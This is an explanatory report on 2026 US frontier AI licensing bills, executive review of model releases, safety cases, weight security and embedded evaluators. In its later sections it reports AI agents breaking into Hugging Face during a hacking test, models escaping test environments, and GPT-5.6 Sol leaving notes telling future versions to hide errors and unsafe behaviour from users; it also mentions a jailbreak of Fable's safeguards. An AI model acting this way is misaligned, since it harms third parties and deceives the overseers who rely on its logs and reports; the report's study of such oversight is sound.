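The bill's strongest power is an emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This is a present or impending risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of several ways, such as by helping with a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control. An order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, and would normally extend to modified versions of the model. An assessor who discovered such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

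An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act resembles the suspension of a pathogen laboratory, except that the laboratory had to prove its suitability before starting work. The AI developer can start without permission, and the government must justify stopping it.

### Testing before release

Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a licensing framework in 2023, but their next major AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would instead create a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law. Under the text on Congress.wiki, a site that publishes bills, nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying with the programme, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The rules would apply to systems whose training run used more than 10^26 operations, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, an unofficial summary.

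Under the bill, a developer could release a model only if it took part in the tests and gave the department information about the model when asked, but the model would not have to pass. If the tests went badly, the developer would still have met its duty, and the department would have evidence to take to Congress. The tests would look for "adverse AI incidents", which, according to CongressDocket, another summary site, include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and scheming by the system.

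The fine may not deter the richest companies. At the minimum rate it comes to $365 million a year, less than 2 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, though a court could impose more. A draft bill summarised by Senator Blackburn's office contains an Energy Department programme with the same name, so the idea has more than one Republican supporter.

In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. According to The Decoder, qualified outsiders would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an accompanying essay that the government's early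 actions were at least a year behind the technology.

Anthropic's proposal is modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to approve the design of an airliner before passengers can fly in it. The FAA also separately approves the factory and each aircraft, and licenses the pilot. Anthropic's proposal deals mainly with the equivalent of design approval. It depends on tests that are less settled than those for aircraft, because nobody can yet list all the ways in which a model might misbehave. The proposed agency could act after release as well as before. Amodei's essay, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), calls for releases to be "blocked or reversed" if models fail to meet high safety standards.

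OpenAI had published a blueprint eight days earlier. It would require a federal evaluation before release and set a deadline for the evaluators, but the result could not block the release. This is close to notification, because the company still decides whether to release. The deadline protects developers from an overloaded or hostile agency, though it would be more useful if the agency could block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique by an American think tank, points out that the blueprint specifies pre-emption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, in far more detail than it specifies thresholds, tests or assessors. States could therefore lose their powers before the federal system was ready to replace them.

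### Amodei's principles of November 2026

On November 30, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside the company), speed limits on AI systems that improve AI, and a link between progress in capability and progress in safety.

The main change from June is that the rules would apply before release. Companies would have to assess risks when they train a model or use it internally, as well as when they sell it. Government agencies, or outside testers licensed by the government, would run compulsory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek-language report. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*,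 adds that auditors would use simulated cyberattacks to check how well companies protect their models from theft.

The speed limit would cover a company's internal use of its models, which a release licence misses. A company can use each new model to write code and run experiments for the next one without releasing any of them. Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model in this way. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests letting companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. If each generation of models takes four months to build with the help of the one before, a two-week wait would lengthen the cycle by about an eighth, a 90-day wait would lengthen it by about three-quarters, and a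 nine-month wait would more than triple it.

Under the fifth principle, the government could block the training or release of models that cross a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. This would work as a licence at each threshold, although Amodei does not present it as one. A few hours later, in a post quoted by Deutscher, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly wrote that moving past successive capability thresholds should require proof of sufficient safeguards. This is much closer to Altman's position in 2023 than in 2025.

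The two men's statements leave the hardest details open, including who sets the thresholds and how a company proves its safeguards are sufficient. According to InfoCom, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. Licences would then add to liability, in line with Steven Shavell's argument for using both.

The table compares the proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

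| Proposal | Stage | Who decides | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Development and release | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Either, and systems already in use |
| FRONTIER Act | Continuing review | Licensed assessors; the Secretary of Commerce in an emergency | Development, use or release, if catastrophe is imminent |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Release | The Department of Energy | Release by a developer that does not cooperate |
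| OpenAI's blueprint | Release | Federal evaluators, who only advise | Nothing |
| Anthropic's June proposal | Release | Outside testers and a federal agency | Release, before or after the event |
| Amodei's November principles | Training, internal use and release | Government or licensed testers | Training or release, if safeguards fall behind |

### Laws that do not require a licence

The laws already in force rely on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek a fine of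 up to $1 million for a violation, but it cannot refuse permission for a model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It also requires large developers to register with a state office. Illinois has passed legislation covering frontier developers, again without requiring a licence.

The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model's training reaches 10^25 operations, or when the developer knows that it will. The law presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk", though the developer can argue that it does not. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. It can release the model without waiting for approval, so the Act lacks the first of a licence's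 four parts, but it includes the last because the Commission can later require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

These laws may be becoming more like a licence. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered officials to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### One developer under three texts

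Most of these texts use training computation as a trigger because developers can estimate it before they start. A common approximation for language models is

*C = 6ND*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) used for each piece of text, and *D* is the number of pieces of text, or tokens, in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just above the usual American threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, later training counts too. A developer that used 0.9 × 10^26 operations at first and added 0.2 × 10^26 to improve the model's reasoning would cross the line.

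Suppose a company called Alder has just trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It earned $300 million last year and $450 million over three years, and it spent $4 billion on AI in those three years.

| Text | How it classifies Alder | What Alder must do |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Covered, like any developer above 10^26 | Join the federal testing programme before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Large, but not very large | Register, publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit |
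| California's SB 53 | A frontier developer, but not a large one | Publish a report on the model and report incidents |

Alder would have no licensed assessor under the FRONTIER Act, although its model could be as dangerous as one from a company ten times its size. The larger company would also fall outside the "large" class if it had spent the same $4 billion but had not yet sold anything, because a company has to meet both the spending and revenue tests. Revenue thresholds protect small businesses from paperwork, but a company's revenue has little to do with what its model can do.

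If Alder's engineers found a more efficient method and trained an equally capable model with 6 × 10^25 operations, it would not count as a frontier model under any of the three texts, though it would still exceed the European threshold. A fixed compute threshold misses a larger number of dangerous models as training becomes more efficient, and it also catches more ordinary ones as computing gets cheaper.

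The power to adjust the threshold therefore matters as much as its starting point. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department may only raise the thresholds. It could exempt harmless models, but covering dangerous ones below 10^26 would require a new act of Congress. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, which Congress would have to approve, according to CongressDocket. The head of the department proposed by Sanders and Casar would have the most discretion. The European Commission can change its threshold and designate a smaller model as risky.

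Reports of Anthropic's June proposal differ on how its tests combine, which affects who would need permission. BestHub, a technology site, reports that the proposal covers models that used more than 10^25 operations and came from a company with either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants FAA-style testing for frontier AI releases*, meeting any one of these tests is enough. Alder would be covered under both versions, but a company that earned $600 million from models below the computing threshold would be covered only under The Executive Brief's.

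Measured capability is a more direct trigger because it concerns what the model can do. The AI Futures Project suggests the government could use a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges results from many tests. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so this trigger suits release and internal use better than the start of training. Developers could also tune a model to score just under the limit, and the project recommends including private tests to make this harder. A regulator could combine the two methods, using computation to decide which models to test and the test results to decide which need permission.

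### Private licences for users

AI companies already decide who may use some dangerous capabilities. A model that finds security flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who break in. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives people and organisations fuller use of its models for defensive work if they verify who they are. In April Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and around 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

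These programmes have all four parts of a licence: the company withholds the capability by default, checks applicants, sets terms of use and can cut off anyone who breaks them. But they do not meet Biber and Ruhl's definition of a permit, because no statute or government agency is involved and applicants cannot ask a court to review a refusal. The company can write its own criteria, and it has a commercial interest in admitting large customers.

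One advantage of private vetting is that the company can see how people use the model and withdraw access within minutes, whereas police who revoke a gun permit have to collect the gun. The company can also give a hospital's security team more freedom than an anonymous customer, without withholding the model from everyone. User licences could therefore address the main weakness of a release licence, which treats every user alike.

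The control works only while the company runs the model on its own computers, because anyone who obtains the model's files can use them without its permission. Applicants can also try several companies, much as GAO's investigators placed small orders with different sellers of radioactive material. Unless the companies share information, a suspicious applicant rejected by one may go to a competitor. A public licence could set a common standard and a right of appeal, but none of the main federal proposals focuses on licensing users.

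### Prospects in the new Congress

All three bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their supporters will have to introduce them again. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that Democrats will take control of both the House and the Senate that month, and thinks the White House may respond coolly to new AI rules.

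Democrats do not agree on what to pass. Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by repeating that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Wilkins thinks the party's moderates may not support the ban. Amodei's plan also has few declared allies. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

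The parties share some common ground. In September, a bipartisan group of ten House members urged their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Hawley and Obernolte, both Republicans, have bills that would test or audit developers instead of licensing them. Such bills look more likely to pass than a permit system. Most bills need 60 of the 100 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats will need Republican help. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

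## Government control of AI releases in the United States in 2026

None of the licensing bills has become law, but in June 2026 the federal government controlled when the public could use the newest models from two AI companies. It stopped Anthropic with an export-control letter and delayed OpenAI with a request. Officials describe the system as voluntary, while critics call it a licence without rules.

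### The executive order of June 2

The White House began drafting an order on AI and cybersecurity after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April. According to The Next Web, an early draft required a 90-day government review before release. President Trump called off the signing on May 21, worried that the order "could dull America's edge", and signed a narrower one on June 2.

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to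 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that this puts an intelligence agency in charge of the decision instead of a civilian body. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be covered only if it was also good at hacking.

Section 3 sets a threshold for which models are covered, but no standard that a covered model must meet before release. The 30-day period also offers less protection than it appears to, because it ends when the developer gives the model to trusted partners, and the order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that.

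The order states that nothing in Section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer applies only to Section 3. Another part of the order preserves the agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The letter to Anthropic

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government letter at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 ordering it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched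 off both models for everyone.

A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), and Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended it before a House committee.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the bureau privately tell a company that it needs a licence to export something, effective immediately. Kessler testified that such letters do not need the review by other departments that licence applications normally get, according to S&P Global (2026).

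It is doubtful whether using an AI model over the internet counts as an export. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But Fable's users receive only its answers, not the files that make up the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this as a release is "a considerable stretch", because under the bureau's own guidance potential access to technology is not a release. The article also notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from all countries.

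The government's best reply is that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. According to the Harvard article, however, people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, and the rules still do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), law professor Alan Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible. He points out that the rules cover information needed to develop controlled items, which might include a model's instructions for a cyberattack. That would justify controls on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use. He adds that export controls had not traditionally covered remote access, so the House passed a bill in January to extend them to it.

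### What the two sides said about the danger

Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, which Rozenshtein summarises, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

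Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was narrow and that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tested the same task on competitors' models and its own older ones, several less capable models found the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model tested could do that too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

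Anthropic's account is more specific, but the company had an obvious interest in getting its product back. The government has not published an assessment that would let outsiders compare the two accounts. Kessler told the committee that assessing models is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later agreed that both the original safeguards and the improved ones were extraordinarily strong. If the original safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why cutting off every user was justified.

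On June 26 the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, so officials were approving domestic users even though the letter concerned only foreigners. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable became available again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but refused harmless coding requests more often. It had also committed to earlier government access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a shared industry standard. Anthropic presented these commitments partly as a continuation of existing work, and it is not public whether officials demanded any of them. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve"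 Fable, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26 as a limited preview. The company confirmed in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that the government had asked it to start with a small group of partners and that it had told officials who they were. It objected to making this restriction "the long-term default" because doing so would also keep models from people defending computer systems.

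Other details come from press reports. An unnamed source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026) that two White House offices had made the request, and that Lutnick wanted all relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved the model. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. About 20 companies took part in the preview. On July 8, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

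OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. Axios's source partly supports this, saying that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the letter to Anthropic. But by late June the company knew what could happen if it refused. Kessler made this explicit in July, saying that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's procedure.

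### The unpublished framework and the September accord

In late July, Hess wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026) that it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was really voluntary. The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August, according to an official quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House had not published it by September, so the public could not see how it resolved these questions.

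Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the big developers had read the rules in a preview that developers of open-source models largely missed. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the rules. Unless they are published, a small developer could build a model without knowing what reviewers would want to see, which adds to the advantage that established firms already have under specific licences.

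On September 29 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with Trump. The accord is voluntary and relies mostly on internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has called the approach "self-policing".

White House officials met the companies on December 3 to set deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By December 31, each company should have an internal safety team and an external auditor. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and an independent board committee should aim to have met to review compliance. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. None of these steps makes a release depend on the auditor's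 findings.

### Comparing the system with a licence

The table separates the legal rules from what happened in the two cases.

| Part of a licence | In law | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Default prohibition | Only on foreigners' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days | On everyone's use of those models, and on the wide release of GPT-5.6 |
| Published criteria | None | None |
| Named decision-maker | The NSA's director for coverage, and Commerce for export licences | Commerce for Anthropic, and several offices for OpenAI |
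| Deadline for a decision | None | None, though the cases took 18 and 12 days |
| Reasons | None required by the order | Mostly oral for Anthropic, and brief in public |
| Appeal | None under the order, and very limited under export law | Negotiation |
| Withdrawal | Through an export-control letter, on disputed authority | Used once |

An appeal would have been difficult. The executive order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Export law exempts the bureau's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the usual notice before an agency withdraws a licence and the usual route to court. A company can generally appeal within the bureau, but here Kessler would have had to overrule the Secretary he worked for. Legion Legaltech, an outside company, sued over the letter a week before Commerce withdrew the controls.

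The system could therefore stop a release, but it lacked most protections for applicants. By contrast, a gun dealer facing license revocation knows which rule the ATF thinks he broke and can take the case to a federal judge.

### Critics and defenders

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to a president exercising this power alone and in secret. Officials could, in its example, name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. It wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review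 and possibly a congressional override.

It also calls the letter to Anthropic a "stark contradiction" of the executive order. That is a fair comment on the administration's promises but not on the law, because the order's disclaimer did not limit the Commerce Department's export powers.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, came to a similar conclusion from the right. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he called the system "de facto involuntary licensing" and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a licence. But he prefers a different form of regulation. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that the law should cover large AI developers, not particular models or uses. The government would then examine how a company manages its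 risks, and would have less reason to rule on each release.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to set and enforce minimum standards. Its paper *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the administration is "regularly preventing" releases, which goes further than the two documented cases. ARI proposes an emergency order that would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent.

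Under ARI's rule, the June 12 letter would have lapsed at 5:21 p.m. the following Monday unless the government had gone to court. If it had, a judge could have compared the Amazon report with Anthropic's tests. The order could have remained in force during the case, but only for a fixed period.

The administration says that companies share their models voluntarily and that it intervenes only when the danger requires it. Axios's source said officials intervened over GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like" capability, not because they were becoming stricter in general. Kessler told Congress that more regulation does not mean more national security.

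There are reasonable arguments for quick and secret action, but they justify less than the government did. If a jailbreak does turn a public model into a weapon, a month of consultation gives attackers a month to use it. Publishing the technique would help them, and publishing the test questions would let developers train their models to pass. But the NRC can order a company to stop immediately and hold the hearing afterwards, so a regulator can act quickly and still allow an appeal. Officials could also keep the test questions secret while publishing who decides, how long a review may take and what level of risk is too high.

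### How an authority acts without a test

Officials used the export control power they had, although it did not fit the problem. They were concerned about a flaw in Fable's safeguards, but the letter restricted users by nationality and also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design. The restriction ended up cutting off Americans as well. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where goods pass through physical chokepoints. A law written for AI releases could have let officials order a repair or restrict only the hacking functions.

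The restriction ended through bargaining because there was no test for lifting it. A suspended pathogen laboratory can check its repairs against published rules, but Anthropic had to find out what would satisfy the officials it was negotiating with. Its new filter addressed the jailbreak, but its offer of computing power for government research did not make Fable safer. A smaller company might have had less to offer.

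Other companies have reason to ask permission even if they do not need it. Reddy (2026) explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that a developer must approach the government to learn whether the classified threshold covers its model, and that taking part gives it a say in who gets early access. Reddy acknowledges that a developer could decline, making the framework irrelevant, but thinks this unlikely after what happened to Anthropic.

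The lack of criteria also makes favouritism hard to prove or rule out. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Two weeks later, officials also restricted OpenAI, which suggests that they were worried about the models' capabilities and not just about Anthropic, though they gave Anthropic a binding order and only made a request of OpenAI. OpenAI's cooperation before its launch could explain the difference, but Anthropic had also worked with the government for weeks on testing Fable's safeguards. A published standard would let outsiders check whether the two models called for different treatment.

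Speed was one advantage of the informal process over many licensing systems. Both models reached the public within three weeks, while a new pathogen laboratory can wait years for approval. Clearance may slow down if more companies need it at once, since officials have no deadline. Both cases also concerned hacking, so we can infer little from them about how the government would treat a model that was dangerous in some other way.

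## Screening, inspecting and sanctioning an AI developer

If Congress replaced the improvised controls of June 2026 with a licence that had published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, officials would still have to decide what to ask an applicant, what to inspect on a visit and what to stop when something went wrong. The table shows how far the older regimes can help.

| Step | What carries over | What does not | What could replace it |
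|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Vetting staff who can reach the most dangerous material | Checking whether the applicant exists or has a criminal record | A written argument that the company can control its model |
| Conditions | Secure storage, a responsible person, incident reports | Counting the dangerous items | Limits on copying, and rules for use inside the company |
| Inspection | Watching the work and interviewing staff | Visits a year or more apart | Evaluators who work inside the company |
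| Sanctions | Stopping one activity before stopping everything | Assuming that only the holder suffers | Separate orders for training, internal use and release |

### Who can reach the weights

A licensing office for frontier AI would have few applicants and would already know them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the risks from AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) inside frontier developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers just four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Nobody could pass off a shell company as one of these, the way GAO's investigators passed one off as a legitimate user of radioactive materials. Officials would also learn less about such a company from a criminal records search than from its public history of lawsuits and accidents.

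Checks on individual staff remain useful, especially for people who can copy a model's weights, the parameters stored in its files. The closest precedent is the suitability review for people with access to Tier 1 pathogens, which the government introduced after the Ivins case. A developer could keep the list of people with access short, look into each person's history and ask colleagues to report worrying behaviour.

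### The safety case as an application

Vetting staff does not show whether the company can control what it builds. Nuclear operators address a similar problem by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers write them too. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a regulator uses it to decide whether the work may go ahead.

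A safety case has four parts. The examples come from the paper's own sketch, which is only an illustration.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which model, and in what use | A model with 1 trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free account |
| Objective | What counts as safe enough | Less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people |
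| Argument | Why the model meets the objective | It is not capable enough to cause serious harm, even if it tries |
| Evidence | Why the reviewer should believe the argument | Test results, expert advice and attacks by outside testers |

The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, just as licensing prohibits an activity by default. The scope also limits how long the approval lasts. In the sketch, the developer allows for a year of improvements in how people use the model, and for some further training. If the model improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new case. A licence that worked this way would expire once the model had improved beyond what the case allowed, rather than on a set date as a pathogen registration does.

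Developers already publish safety frameworks, which are company-wide plans for handling risk. A developer could keep every promise in its framework and still lack a good safety case, because a safety case must also show why keeping those promises makes a particular model safe.

Tests alone cannot prove a very low risk. If each test fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the rough rule that after *n* clean tests, we can be 95 per cent confident only that *p* is below 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 0.03 per cent, which means up to 300 failures a day for a model that handles a million similar tasks daily. To support the sketch's objective from experience alone, a developer would need about 30 million years without a disaster, so most of the support has to come from the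 argument.

The easiest argument that a model is safe is that it lacks the ability to do serious harm. Developers can no longer make this argument for every danger, as the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview shows. For more capable models, Buhl and colleagues suggest arguing instead that the safeguards work, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. They acknowledged in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to establish either reliably.

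Critics say that safety cases in other industries give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write or review. There is little evidence on whether they prevent accidents, though most practitioners think they work. The applicant also has an interest in reaching a favourable conclusion, so the process depends heavily on the reviewer.

A review of one of Anthropic's risk reports shows how a licence application could fail. The report, published in February 2026, covered the risks of Anthropic's models, including the risk from automating AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the section on that risk and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and questions. METR also thought that Anthropic had missed the possibility of an early, substantial acceleration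 in AI research. A licensing authority could have sent the application back, but no rule required Anthropic to change anything, although it submitted its August report to METR as well.

Reviewers also need access to non-public evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on such evidence, including internal tests. For an earlier review, in October 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. The company gave this access voluntarily, and a licensing law would have to require it.

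### Conditions for copying, reporting and internal use

Most of a pathogen laboratory's duties would apply directly to an AI developer. The developer would secure the model's weights, name someone responsible for them, keep records and report accidents. But as with bacteria, a thief can take a copy and leave the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

The developer can instead limit how fast data leaves its systems. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 1 trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes. If no more than 10 gigabytes could leave the system each day, a thief on the network would need 200 days to take all the weights, which would give the developer time to notice. The cap would not stop someone from walking out with a disk, so the developer would still need guards and staff checks. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a licence cannot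 recall them. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot revoke access to its own open models.

A company can report an incident only once it knows about it. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not discover until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. A 72-hour reporting deadline that started with that discovery would have expired ten days after the attack ended.

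Better logs could help companies notice problems sooner, but the logs need protection from the models. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Regulators of radioactive materials don't face this problem, because a caesium source cannot alter its own records. In October METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' actions as critical to security. A licence could require logs that agents cannot edit.

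The conditions also need to apply before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so a rule limited to released models would not have covered them. Conditions for internal use could require the company to monitor its agents, restrict their internet access and get approval before running large groups of them together.

Outside testers also need rules. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic imposed new requirements on organisations that run high-risk tests for it after its models broke out of test environments. Attackers also target testers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

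### Inspecting a model before the next one replaces it

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the top model on its capability index keeps the lead for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, the leading model would change about nine times in 14 months, the average gap between inspections of an American pathogen laboratory. Each developer replaces its own best model less often, because the next leader may come from another company, but an annual inspector would still find much of the previous inspection out of date.

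Reviewing documents alone can take more than seven weeks. METR published its review of Anthropic's February report on May 8, and its reviews of two sections of the August report on October 20 and November 5.

A visiting inspector would also be unlikely to see an accident as it happened. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so an inspector who came for one day every 14 months would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of visiting during it.

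Continuous inspection has precedents, such as the NRC's resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Anthropic compares its own evaluators to the examiners regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Government testers already have a more limited role, since testing a finished model does not show how the company trained it or what its staff do with it. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, access to major new models before and after release, as FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported.

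### The embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access". Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to keeping the promise.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that in mid-October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing what was removed.

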